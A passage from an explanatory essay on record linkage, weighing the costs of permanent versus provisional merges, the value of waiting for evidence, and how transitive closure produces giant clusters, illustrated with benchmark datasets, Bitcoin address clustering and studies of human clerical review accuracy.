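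*Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (Stringham, 2021) uses the same losses to link Union Army recruits to the 1900 US census, but omits the undecided option for simplicity. Its software sets N and F to 1 and W to 2 by default, so it links any pair with a match probability above one half. That may be reasonable for historians, who keep their source files and can try other settings, as Stringham does. An agent that used the same default for permanent merges would combine two customers' records at a match probability of 51%.

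### When a reviewer is worth paying

The 77 cents for waiting and Sadinle's R both treat the cost of settling a doubtful case as a single number. In practice, a reviewer costs money and still gets some cases wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, separates the two. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, and it is purely theoretical, but the decision has the same form. Let q be the probability that the program's answer is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a review and r the probability that the answer is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

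q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose a review costs $2 and leaves 2% of answers wrong. If an error costs $50, the program should send the reviewer any answer whose probability of being correct is below 0.94. If an error costs $500, the cut-off is 0.976, and if it costs $50,000, the cut-off is just under 0.98. As the cost of an error grows, the price of the review matters less and the cut-off approaches 0.98. It never passes 0.98, because above that point the reviewer is wrong more often than the program.

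Taken literally, this would mean that an agent 98.5% sure of a $50,000 merge should go ahead without asking anyone. But the formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the reviewer's error rate doesn't depend on q. If a reviewer can only approve or reject a proposed merge, the worst they can do to a correct one is reject it, which leaves a missed match that does little harm.

Suppose the reviewer approves 20% of the false merges and rejects 5% of the correct ones, and a missed match costs $3. Accepting a merge at 98.5% confidence has an expected cost of $750. Reviewing it is worthwhile because that lowers the expected cost to about $152, of which $150 comes from false merges that the reviewer approves. A removable link might cost less than either, but Lonkar compares only acceptance and review.

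### What it is worth to keep a choice open

So far, each calculation has compared actions using the evidence available today. A permanent merge also gives up the chance to decide later with better evidence. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of loss in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a related result the same year. They studied investments that can't be reversed, such as developing wild land.

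Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. A planner can develop the land now or leave it. If the planner leaves it, they will learn what it is worth before choosing again. If B₀ is the second-period benefit without development and B₁ the benefit with it, the value of keeping the option is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

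where E means the expected value. The first term is what the planner can expect by learning and then choosing. The second is what they can expect by choosing on today's information. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something new can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose two J. Smith records have a match probability of 0.95. If they match, a single record saves the company $10 a month for two months. If they don't, a permanent merge costs $300. Merging now is worth 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $300, or $4, which is better than never merging. But if the company will learn for certain after one month whether the records match, it can wait and merge only if they do, which is worth 0.95 × $10, or $9.50. Waiting is therefore worth $5.50 more than merging now.

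The reason, following Graham-Tomasi (1985) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, is that the benefit of acting early must cover the expected loss in the cases where the decision-maker would later want to reverse the decision. Here, merging a month early has an expected benefit of $9.50 and an expected loss of $15. If the company had to merge now or never, it should merge above a match probability of 0.94. Because it can wait and learn more, it should merge now only above 0.97.

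The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay achieves nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. In the J. Smith example, waiting beats merging now only if the chance of settling the question within the month is above about 42%. An agent gains nothing by waiting if it never looks at the pair again, or if it repeats a search that would return the same page whether or not the records match.

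A provisional link removes most of the cost of waiting. Suppose it brings $8 of the $10 monthly saving if the records match, and costs $5 a month if they don't. The company then expects $7.35 in the first month and $9.50 in the second, once it knows whether they match, for a total of $16.85. Even if no new evidence arrived, keeping the provisional link for both months would be worth $14.70, compared with $4 from merging permanently now. If the company can use a provisional link and will learn the truth in a month, it should merge permanently now only if the probability of a match is above about 0.993.

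Economists have argued about how widely the result applies. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the dispute concerns decisions about how much to invest, where some earlier papers found exceptions. For all-or-nothing choices, such as merging two records, the case for delay can hold even when waiting has a cost. But merging immediately is sometimes better. If a false merge cost $100 instead of $300, merging the two J. Smiths now would be worth $14 and waiting only $9.50.

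People seem to follow this logic at least some of the time. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) report strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will commit less now. To do the same, an AI agent would need the option to wait and a reason to value it, which the goal proposed by Papadakis and colleagues does not supply.

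### Working with rough costs

Thresholds can be useful even when nobody knows exactly what a false merge costs. The J. Smith figures are invented, and the publisher's were provisional. Tepping accepts that estimates of the less tangible losses may rest largely on judgement, but writes that "even rough guesses at the cost function are extremely useful". The program only has to place a match probability in the right range, and a small error near a cut-off does little harm because the actions on either side cost almost the same. If the true cost of a false link were $12 instead of $6.01, for example, the cut-off for a final link would move only from 0.92 to 0.96.

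Larger errors in the estimated cost of a false link matter more, but mostly when the estimate is too low. If a false link really costs $6.01 and the designer sets it at $601, the program will link some pairs provisionally when it could have linked them for good, and lose at most 41 cents on each. If a false link really costs $601 and the designer sets it at $6.01, the program will link a pair with a match probability of 0.93 for good, at an expected cost of about $42, when a provisional link would have cost 46 cents. So if provisional links are cheap, it is safer to guess high. Small losses can still add up if an agent leaves many thousands of links unresolved.

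Companies may underestimate the cost of a wrong merge. If the second J. Smith misses an appointment because the reminder went to the first, much of the harm falls on the second, and a company that counts only its own expenses will leave it out. Lonkar suggests that business and risk managers define the loss together, considering how severe, reversible and detectable the error is. Where they have no good basis for a dollar figure, they should rank errors by severity instead.

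It may also be better to improve the basic cost estimates before refining the value of waiting. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that the value of waiting, called option value, justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than how the forest itself was valued. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, found a much larger option value. The implied value of being able to learn more before committing was over 75% of respondents' average willingness to pay for the improvement, although the sample had only 158 people.

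A high cut-off also requires accurate match probabilities, which are hard to verify. Lonkar calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 1,000. By the same formula, showing that a group of pairs meets the 0.9993 cut-off would take about 4,400 checked pairs, all true matches.

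## How one wrong link joins many records

If records A and B describe the same restaurant, and B and C do too, then A and C must describe the same restaurant. Many entity resolution programs apply this logic by putting two records in the same cluster whenever a chain of accepted matches connects them, a step known as transitive closure. But a match is only a guess, and a matcher may accept A with B and B with C even though it would reject A with C.

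Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, a study from Walmart, use three restaurant listings to show how this goes wrong:

| Record | Name | Phone | Address | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Sakura Sushi | 503-0147 | 42 Oak St | Portland |
| R2 | Sakura Sushi | – | – | – |
| R3 | Sakura Sushi | 206-9283 | 8 Elm Ave | Seattle |

The matcher gives R1 and R2 a score of 0.91, gives R2 and R3 a score of 0.88, and accepts both pairs. It never compares R1 with R3, which have different phone numbers and addresses. Transitive closure then joins all three records, so restaurants in two cities are treated as one.

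R2 scores well against both restaurants because it contains nothing that could conflict with either. But it can belong to only one of them, so Pavani and colleagues can't be right to label both links correct. For the same reason, its two match probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The scores add up to 1.79, so at least one is far too high.

The chance of an error grows with the length of a chain, even when the match probabilities are accurate. If each link has a match probability of 0.95 and the errors are independent, the chance that ten links in a row are all correct is 0.60. Transitive closure still merges the first and last records, just as it merges two directly linked ones.

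*TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025) looks for errors by running the matcher on the pairs that closure joins indirectly and counting how many it rejects. A cluster with many rejections probably contains a false link, and this test requires no checked examples. People then label some pairs from the worst clusters, and the matcher trains on their answers. The program then removes more doubtful links before checking which to restore.

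In experiments with several data sources, this raised F1 by an average of 24.42 points over ordinary pairwise matching. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, with recall, the share of true pairs that the program finds. The method suits the Sakura Sushi case because R1 and R3 clearly conflict. It would help little with twins at one address if the matcher accepted every pair of their records as a match.

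### The arithmetic of a false link

A false link between a cluster of a records and a cluster of b records creates a × b false pairs. Pavani and colleagues give a longer version of their example, with two full listings for Portland, two for Seattle and the sparse one. If the sparse listing belongs to Portland, joining all five creates 3 × 2 = 6 false pairs out of 10. A false link between two clusters of 100 records each creates 10,000 false pairs.

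False links do much more damage when they form a chain. Suppose 100 customers have three records each, which gives 300 true pairs. Just 99 false links can join all the records into a single cluster of 44,850 pairs, which lowers precision from 100% to about 0.7%.

A program should therefore usually demand a higher match probability before it joins larger clusters. At the magazine publisher's prices, a false link cost $6.01 and a missed match $2.59. If every false pair costs $6.01, but leaving two clusters apart costs $2.59 whatever their size, a program that must either link or separate for good should link only when

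P > 6.01ab/(6.01ab + 2.59).

The cut-off is 0.70 for two single records, 0.965 for clusters of three and four, and 0.9957 for two clusters of ten. It would stay at 0.70 if the harm from a missed match also grew with a × b, but for many businesses that harm probably grows more slowly. A customer with two accounts may get two copies of a letter however many old records each account contains, while someone undoing a false merge has to sort all of those records.

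Larger clusters also have more chances to acquire a false link. If a matcher wrongly accepts one comparison in 1,000, two unrelated records have a 0.1% chance of being joined. Two unrelated clusters of ten records each allow 100 comparisons, and closure merges the clusters if any one of them produces a false link. If errors are independent, the chance of that is about 9.5%. Extra matching passes add more chances. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) recounts an earlier warning from Gu and colleagues that when a program combines several passes by closure, a false match can spread from one pass to another.

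The theory of random graphs describes what happens across a whole database. Suppose false links fall at random between clusters, and each cluster has c of them on average. If c is below 1, the damage stays local: the average cluster ends up in a group of 1/(1 − c) clusters, which is two when c is 0.5 and ten when c is 0.9. Above 1, a giant cluster forms. The share of clusters inside it, S, satisfies

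S = 1 − e^(−cS).

The last term is the probability that a cluster stays outside the giant one because none of its false links leads into it. The giant cluster absorbs 58% of all clusters when c is 1.5 and 80% when c is 2. Since each link touches two clusters, c reaches the danger point of 1 when there are only half as many false links as clusters.

A matcher can pass this point just because the database has grown. In the earlier example, where two files listed the same 100,000 people, a false-link rate of one in a million produced 10,000 false links, or 0.2 per person. With a million people, the files would have 100 times as many pairs, and the same rate would produce a million false links, or two per person. Closure would then put about four fifths of the people in one cluster. Blocking slows this growth by reducing the number of comparisons, but a trial on a small sample can still look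 safe when the full file would have much of its data joined into one cluster.

False links in real data tend to concentrate on sparse records, common names and shared phone numbers, which lets a giant cluster form with fewer false links. When links are unevenly spread, a giant cluster forms if the average of k(k − 2) is above zero, where k is the number of false links a cluster has. Suppose 1% of clusters have ten false links each, 20% have one and the rest have none. Clusters then average only 0.3 false links, yet a giant cluster forms and absorbs about 7% of all clusters.

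### Verified merging

Pavani and colleagues propose checking two clusters against each other before joining them. Their method, verified merging, works as follows:

1. Each record joins the cluster of its highest-scoring neighbour, provided that the score is above the threshold.
2. The program looks for pairs of clusters with at least one accepted link between them, and picks up to three representative records from the middle of each.
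3. The matcher compares every representative of one cluster with every representative of the other, which takes up to nine comparisons.
4. If any comparison scores below the threshold or breaks a fixed rule, the two clusters stay apart.

If links connect three or more clusters, the program checks every pair of clusters separately so that it doesn't reintroduce transitive closure at this stage. In the Sakura Sushi example, R2 first joins R1, its best match. Because R2 is also linked to R3, the program then compares R1 with R3. Their phone numbers conflict, so the program keeps the Portland and Seattle records separate.

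The method is deliberately biased against merging, so it can block correct merges. If the matcher accepts each true pair with a probability of 0.95 and its errors are independent, all nine comparisons succeed only 63% of the time. Missing some correct merges may be worthwhile when a merge is permanent.

Pavani and colleagues tested three clustering methods on six public datasets. The baseline assigns each record directly to a cluster and doesn't follow chains of links. The scores below are pair-F1, which counts every pair of records that share a cluster:

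| Dataset | Records | Entities | Baseline precision | Baseline F1 | Closure F1 | Verified merging F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 752 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (research papers) | 1,879 | 182 | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geo Settlements | 3,054 | 820 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (research papers) | 66,879 | 61,604 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
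| MusicBrainz | 193,750 | 100,000 | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV | 5,000,000 | 3,500,840 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Closure helps most on Cora, which has about ten records per entity. The baseline splits each entity's records into small groups and finds only about 19% of the true pairs, judging by its precision and F1. Closure joins the groups and raises this share to about 86%. On NCV, however, closure creates such large clusters that only about one pair in 1,000 is correct.

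F1 counts a false pair and a missed pair as equally bad, which makes it a poor guide to permanent merges. On Cora, closure has a slightly higher F1 than verified merging, but 8.6% of the pairs it joins are false, compared with 0.6% for verified merging. An agent that couldn't undo its merges would do better with verified merging, despite the lower F1.

Verified merging isn't always the safest choice either. On MusicBrainz it roughly halves the baseline's F1, so leaving the baseline clusters alone would have been better. About half of the pairs in those clusters are already wrong, and a matcher that makes so many mistakes can't reliably verify its own matches.

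### When closure is safe

The results of Pavani and colleagues contradict their conclusion that closure is safe when baseline precision is above 0.9 and creates giant clusters when it is below 0.5. Geo Settlements has a baseline precision of 0.994, yet closure chains together similar but distinct places, cutting precision to 0.720 and F1 from 0.889 to 0.771. Cora starts with slightly lower precision and gains a great deal from closure. DBLP-Scholar is the only dataset that starts below 0.5, and its F1 falls only from 0.424 to 0.371. The two datasets that collapse, MusicBrainz and NCV, start at 0.509 and 0.500.

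MusicBrainz and NCV are also the two largest datasets. This fits the random-graph result that the same matcher has more chances to make errors in a bigger file, but six datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from other causes.

A matcher's own test score seems an even weaker guide. When Pavani and colleagues compared matchers on held-out data, the best one scored an F1 of 0.964 on MusicBrainz and 0.993 on NCV. The baseline clusters reached only 0.540 and 0.667, and they don't explain why. Anyone who approved an agent's merges based on the matcher's scores would have had little warning of this drop under closure.

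The settings probably differed between the three clustering methods, which weakens the comparison. If all three had started from the same accepted links, closure would have found at least as many true pairs as verified merging, because it joins everything the links connect. But on Geo Settlements, the published figures imply a recall of about 0.83 for closure and 0.96 for verified merging. Pavani and colleagues also tuned about 40 settings for each dataset and used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The collapses on the two largest datasets are still hard to explain without chaining.

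### Sparse records and vetoes

A system can also reject many bad links before clustering begins. Pavani and colleagues group pairs by the number of fields that both records have filled in, and learn a separate threshold for each group. The threshold for pairs with fewer shared fields must be at least as high as the threshold for pairs with more. If pairs whose only shared field is the name needed a score of 0.95, neither of the Sakura Sushi links would pass. Another rule rejects pairs that share too few fields for any matcher to judge.

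If both records contain a certain identifier, such as a phone number, and the two values are too different, a veto sets the match score to zero, however well the other fields match. An expert in the data chooses which fields can trigger a veto, and can also write rules for misleading agreements, such as when two restaurants in a food court share an address and a phone line.

Pavani and colleagues measured the effect on purity, which is the share of records that belong to the most common entity in their cluster:

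| Dataset | Purity with one threshold for all pairs | Change from separate thresholds (points) | Further change from vetoes (points) | Final purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 51.6% | +1.5 | +31.3 | 84.4% |
| MusicBrainz | 77.7% | +8.4 | +3.6 | 89.7% |
| DBLP-Scholar | 95.4% | +4.4 | −0.3 | 99.5% |
| Cora | 95.9% | +2.1 | +0.1 | 98.1% |
| NCV | 97.4% | +1.5 | −0.3 | 98.6% |
| Geo Settlements | 98.3% | +0.4 | −0.2 | 98.5% |

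The separate thresholds help most on MusicBrainz, and the vetoes help most on Restaurants. Pavani and colleagues credit the vetoes with a gain of 32.8 points on Restaurants, but that figure includes the gain from the thresholds. On three datasets, the vetoes slightly lower purity.

These gains don't reflect missed matches, since a program that never linked any records would have a purity of 100%. The Restaurants figures can't come from the same clusters as the earlier F1 scores, because clusters with perfect pair precision would have perfect purity.

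A veto works only if two records have conflicting values. One J. Smith record has a mobile number and the other has a work email address, so neither field can trigger a veto. A veto also can't stop closure from joining R1 and R3 if nothing compares them, so verified merging applies the vetoes again between clusters.

### When a merge changes later matches

Closure works from a fixed set of links. Other programs merge two records and then compare the result with the rest of the database, so each merge affects later ones. If the merged record keeps every value from both originals, it can match records that would have matched only one of them.

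Suppose a program has wrongly merged the two Sakura Sushi restaurants and stored both phone numbers and both addresses. New listings from either city now match the merged record. If the phone veto requires agreement with only one stored number, it no longer separates Portland listings from Seattle ones, and the conflict that would have revealed the false merge disappears. If the program keeps only the Portland number instead, an ordinary Seattle listing seems to conflict with a record that contains Seattle data.

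The order of merging can matter as well. Write a ≈ b if two records match, and ⟨a, b⟩ for the record that results from merging them. The final records don't depend on the order if four conditions hold:

- Idempotence: every record matches itself, and merging it with itself changes nothing.
- Commutativity: if a ≈ b then b ≈ a, and ⟨a, b⟩ = ⟨b, a⟩.
- Associativity: ⟨a, ⟨b, c⟩⟩ = ⟨⟨a, b⟩, c⟩ whenever both merges are possible.
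- Representativity: if a ≈ c, then ⟨a, b⟩ ≈ c as well.

Representativity lets a program discard a and b after merging them, because anything that matched either one will also match the merged record. But it means that information from b can never count against a match between a and c.

Vetoes break this condition. If a program merges R2 with R1 first, the merged record has a Portland phone number, and the veto keeps R3 out. If it merges R2 with R3 first, R2 becomes part of the Seattle restaurant. Both results are better than joining all three, but the merge order decides where R2 goes. A program that keeps the originals can compare R2 with both restaurants and leave the match undecided. If an agent permanently merges records as it finds them, R2 goes to whichever restaurant it checks first.

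A merge can change the evidence about records that aren't part of it. In *Collective Entity Resolution in Relational Data*, Bhattacharya and Getoor give the example of two research papers, one by W. Wang, C. Chen and A. Ansari, and the other by L. Li, C. Chen and W. Wang. The two Chens are different people, and so are the two Wangs. If a program wrongly merges the Chens, the Wangs appear to share a co-author, which makes the program more likely to merge them too.

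Correct merges can help in the same way. Bhattacharya and Getoor's program starts with the matches it is surest of, then repeatedly merges the most similar clusters and recalculates the similarity of related ones. It scored higher than a method that compared only the records' own details on all three collections in their test:

| Collection | Own details only | Own details with closure | Collective method |
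|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Physics papers | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| Biology papers | 0.568 | 0.559 | 0.819 |

These F1 scores use each method's best threshold, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. Closure raised the score on the machine-learning papers, where only 3 of 1,185 names were shared by more than one author. It slightly lowered the score on the biology papers, where 84 of the 100 names tested were shared. Bhattacharya and Getoor write that closure also helped on the physics papers, but their published scores show a small fall.

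The first merges need special care because the program "cannot undo any of these initial merge operations". Bhattacharya and Getoor used a fairly permissive starting rule for the machine-learning papers, where it scored 0.942 by itself. On the biology papers, the same rule made many false matches and scored 0.317, so they used a stricter rule that required two exact co-author matches for ambiguous names.

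### Giant clusters of Bitcoin addresses

Benchmarks come with the right answers, so researchers can count every false pair, but they are much less informative about what happens as a database grows for years and its users change their habits. Bitcoin provides evidence about these long-term changes. Its public ledger, the blockchain, lists every payment by address instead of by name. One user can have any number of addresses, and researchers try to work out which ones belong to the same user.

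*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) used two rules to group about 12.1 million Bitcoin addresses. The first rule joins addresses that fund the same payment, since the payer normally needs the private key to each. It produced about 5.6 million clusters.

The second rule uses the change from a payment. Bitcoin users can't spend only part of what they received in an earlier payment, so their software sends the change back to them, often at a new address. If exactly one of the addresses receiving money from a payment has never appeared before, the rule assigns it to the payer. A mistake links the payer to the person or company they paid.

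Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated the error rate by checking whether these supposedly single-use addresses later received more money. At first, 13% did. Many of those payments came from gambling sites that send winnings back to the address that placed the bet, so they didn't show that the guess was wrong. Leaving them out reduced the estimate to 1%. Waiting a day before accepting each link lowered it to 0.28%, and waiting a week to 0.17%, or 7,382 errors. The delay helped because later payments added evidence to the blockchain.

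Even after these precautions, 1.6 million addresses ended up in one cluster, including those of the currency exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the illegal marketplace Silk Road. If the 7,382 known errors had fallen randomly among the 5.6 million clusters, each cluster would have had about 0.003 false links on average, far too few to create a giant cluster. But large services take part in so many payments that false links can easily connect them. The estimate also leaves out wrong guesses that later payments didn't reveal.

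Meiklejohn and colleagues inspected the links and found two user habits that caused errors in the second rule's results. Some users received change at the same address twice, and others sent change sometimes to an address they were already spending from and sometimes to a separate one. In both cases, the payee's new address could look like the payer's change address. The researchers excluded such payments, removed a few other errors by hand and ran the clustering again. They could rerun it because the blockchain still contained every original payment.

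The first rule was less safe than it had looked. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) describes a cluster that originally belonged to Mt. Gox and grew through false links to more than 10 million addresses. It also found 1,955 other clusters with at least 1,000 addresses, but many major services generate clusters of that size. A large cluster is therefore worth investigating, but its size alone doesn't prove an error.

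Without known owners, false links can be hard to identify. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) applied two rules to another cryptocurrency. Used separately, the rules produced 19.2 million and 18.5 million clusters, but used together they produced only 8.8 million. The study concludes that false links are "probably responsible" for the largest clusters and leaves the task of finding those links to later work. Pavani and colleagues had labelled data, so they could measure exactly how much closure reduced precision.

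Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, used the blockchain itself to find some of the correct answers. When a user spends from a change address together with an older address, it reveals that both have the same owner. They collected 35.26 million payments with change addresses identified this way. The labels aren't perfect because they depend on the first rule, but they allow a test on a much larger scale than most benchmarks.

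When Möser and Narayanan applied the 2013 change rule to data up to June 2021, without the manual corrections, 298.4 million addresses fell into one cluster, which included 177 of the 273 services they could identify. They then trained a new model and accepted an address as change only if the model gave it at least a 99% chance. The model's false-positive rate in testing was 0.044%, but merging all linked addresses still produced a cluster of 223.9 million addresses and 113 known services.

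Using evidence against a link prevented most of this damage. If the model gives a receiving address less than a 1% chance of holding the payer's change, the payment probably went to somebody else. The program therefore bans any later merge between the payer's cluster and the recipient's, and it checks both clusters for such bans before each merge. The ban works like a veto, but it protects the whole cluster and stays in force as the cluster grows.

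The bans blocked 413,608 merges and left seven cases in which two known services shared a cluster. Möser and Narayanan accept that some of the blocked merges may have been correct. Two addresses were 40 times as likely to share a cluster under the old rule as under the new method, although the two methods disagreed on only 1.9 million of the 81.1 million payments that both classified.

The bans didn't remove the need for a strict threshold. When Möser and Narayanan loosened it to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the number of cases in which known services shared a cluster rose from 7 to 12. At 1%, it rose to 60.

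## How well human reviewers handle uncertain pairs

In record linkage theory, reviewers decide the doubtful pairs and are assumed to decide every one correctly. If an agent then merges the records irreversibly, a reviewer's mistake can't be undone. Researchers have seldom measured how often reviewers are right. Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, note that there is little systematic research. Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review*, found that earlier studies did not describe their review process adequately.

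### Accuracy on pairs with known answers

*Balancing Privacy and Information Disclosure in Interactive Record Linkage with Visual Masking* (2018) reports an experiment that varied how much of each record reviewers could see. Reviewers judged 84.1% of pairs correctly when they saw everything. Accuracy fell to 74.5% when the values were hidden and they saw only markings of how the values differed. With 30% of the content visible, they were about as accurate as with all of it.

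In *Enhancing Privacy through an Interactive On-demand Incremental Information Disclosure Interface*, Kum, Ragan and colleagues (2019) built 747 test pairs from a large county's 2013 and 2017 voter registers, which gave them the correct answers. The pairs included typing errors, changed names, twins and siblings. Each of 120 participants judged 36 pairs. Some saw every field at once, while others chose which hidden fields to reveal by clicking, either freely or up to a limit.

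Participants who could reveal as much as they liked revealed only about 8%, on a scale that gives rare values more weight. They did not make significantly more errors than people who saw everything. A tight limit led to more errors than a generous one, though the difference barely met the study's threshold for significance. Even under the tight limit, participants used 58% of their allowance on average, perhaps to save the rest for harder pairs.

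These results may understate what trained clerks can do, since the participants were university students and graduates with a median age of 22. Participants were less confident when they were wrong, so an agent could ask reviewers how sure they are and keep a link provisional if they approved it with hesitation.

The experiment also offers a little evidence on fatigue. Some participants finished a second set of 36 pairs within the two-hour session, and their results were similar. But they were presumably the faster workers, and two hours is too short to show much about how fatigue affects a clerk who reviews pairs all week.

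### How often reviewers agree

With real records, researchers usually lack the correct answers, so they measure agreement between reviewers instead. *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* did this with health records in Indiana. Two trained reviewers independently judged each of 15,000 to 16,500 pairs per dataset, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two disagreed on 1.8% of pairs in one dataset and 13.6% in another. The highest rate came from linking a federal death register, which had fairly complete data but fewer fields to compare.

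One reviewer's judgements on the death-register pairs conflicted with a colleague's 59% of the time, which is more than coin tosses would produce. This reviewer may have been clicking the wrong button or been reluctant to declare matches, according to the study. The reviewer had received the same training as everyone else, and an organisation with only one reviewer might never have noticed the problem.

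Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. If each errs independently at a rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of pairs and are both wrong on e². A disagreement rate of 13.6% implies that each reviewer is wrong about 7% of the time and both are wrong on about one pair in 190. The third reviewer never sees those pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the same pairs, such as twins at one address, are likely to mislead both reviewers.

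Reviewers agree much less on pairs that a program has flagged as uncertain. In *Privacy-by-design* (2025), Kum, Ragan and colleagues gave 12 reviewers the uncertain pairs from two collections of patient records, 303 pairs from Texas and 187 from Alabama. The first two reviewers agreed on 83% of the Texas pairs and 58% of the Alabama pairs. Two more reviewers judged the disputed pairs, and the teams then discussed the 43 that were still unresolved, reaching consensus on all but one. Overall, they found that 77% of the Texas pairs and 45% of the Alabama pairs matched.

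Kum and colleagues conclude that most people do not find these pairs uncertain. The Alabama result hardly supports this. Two people who randomly labelled 45% of pairs as matches would agree about 51% of the time, so 58% agreement is only slightly better than chance. In Texas, chance agreement would be about 64%. Kum and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages ignore chance agreement and that they had no correct answers to check against.

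The first round of review took 60 to 90 minutes. For the Alabama pairs, that is 20 seconds to a minute per judgement, depending on how the team divided the work. The later rounds and the meeting took additional time.

A company could require several reviewers to agree before a permanent merge. *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records* applied this rule to 5,740 flagged records in Laos. Its three reviewers found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches, but all three agreed on only 3,191. Requiring unanimity therefore removed 6.4% of the first reviewer's matches, which seems a reasonable loss when a merge is permanent.

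Extra reviewers help less if they already know the proposed answer. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, a study from Rio de Janeiro, the reviewers could see whether each pair had been classified as a match at an earlier stage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a blind check would provide. An agent that asks a reviewer "Merge these duplicates?" reveals its answer in the same way.

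### Missing fields and rare names

Dharmawimala and colleagues tested themselves on samples of difficult pairs, each with 100 true matches and 100 true non-matches, without knowing which were which. Which fields were shown mattered more than how varied the pairs were. The reviewers also seemed to rely on mental models of what a match should look like, which could mislead them when a real match looked unusual.

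Missing data also creates more manual review, and the pairs that most need a reviewer can be the ones with the least information to review. *The impact of administrative dataset characteristics on clerical review* (Wiggins and Stokes, 2017) reports that a record-linkage unit in Tasmania manually reviewed 6% of records for patients admitted to public hospitals, but 78% for a small group of ambulance patients with incomplete names, addresses and hospital numbers.

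Programs have an advantage with names because they can calculate how common each one is across the whole file. Winkler cites a 1975 study by Newcombe and Smith, who found that on good-quality lists of people, a computer alone can often match records better than a computer assisted by highly trained clerks. Reviewers can use name frequencies too, but when Kum and colleagues displayed them as icons, some reviewers found the icons hard to interpret.

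Economists who link historical censuses disagree about how well people and programs perform. *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?* (Bailey, Cole and colleagues) reports that trained reviewers classed 15 to 37% of the links made by widely used algorithms as errors. *Automated Linking of Historical Data* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2019) found several automated methods with false-positive rates below 5%. In its comparison, people made more links than the cautious algorithms but also more false ones. If that finding about people is right, the reviewers in the first study could be wrong about some of the links they classed as errors. A company that wants to avoid false merges can't assume people will be more cautious than its software.

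### Fewer clerks in the US census

The US Census Bureau's experience seems to favour automation. Yancey, in *Record Linkage*, a set of Bureau slides, compares clerical matching with computer-assisted matching in 1988 and 1990:

| Operation | Clerks | Months | Share matched by computer | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical matching | 3,000 | 6 | 0% | 5% |
| Computer-assisted, 1988 | 600 | 1.5 | 70% | 0.5% |
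| Computer-assisted, 1990 | 200 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.2% |

The table is weak evidence that computers eliminated most of the clerks' errors, because it is not a controlled comparison. Winkler confirms the 200 clerks and six weeks for 1990, but describes the 3,000 clerks as an estimate of what the work would otherwise have needed, and gives three months instead of six months. If the 3,000-clerk operation never took place, the 5% error rate must come from somewhere else, and the slides don't give a source.

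The 1988 and 1990 figures are hard to compare as well. The number of clerks fell by two thirds, but the share of matching left to them fell only from 30% to 25%, so the size of the files, the quality of the data or the clerks' tools must have changed too. The error rates cover the whole process, so they don't measure the clerks' accuracy on the difficult cases.

The 1990 clerks judged pairs and also gathered new evidence. Winkler explains that they were needed because some forms lacked both a first name and an age. They looked for the missing details in other sources, and if they couldn't find them, someone often had to visit the household. A person who sees only the two records when approving an agent's merge adds no such evidence.

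In the 1992 Census of Agriculture, software reduced the clerical work from perhaps 36,000 hours (75 clerks for three months) to 6,500. Duplicates in the final file fell to 2%, from 10% five years earlier. The drop in duplicates is good evidence that software can find missed matches, but it doesn't measure false merges.

### Choosing which pairs to review

When an organisation can't review every doubtful pair, it can review a sample to learn where its matcher is reliable. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NHS England and several universities, describes a way to choose the sample. The method sorts pairs into ten bands by match probability, divides each band by which fields agree, by gender and by how ambiguous the records are, and draws a random sample from each group. It samples a larger proportion of a group when the organisation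 wants a more precise estimate of the share of true matches there.

The method uses two measures of ambiguity:

matchability = 1 − P(no match)

perplexity = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability that candidate j is the match, assuming the record has one. Perplexity is the effective number of plausible candidates. A John Doe with three equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 3. If one candidate has a probability of 0.90 and the other two have 0.05 each, the perplexity is about 1.5.

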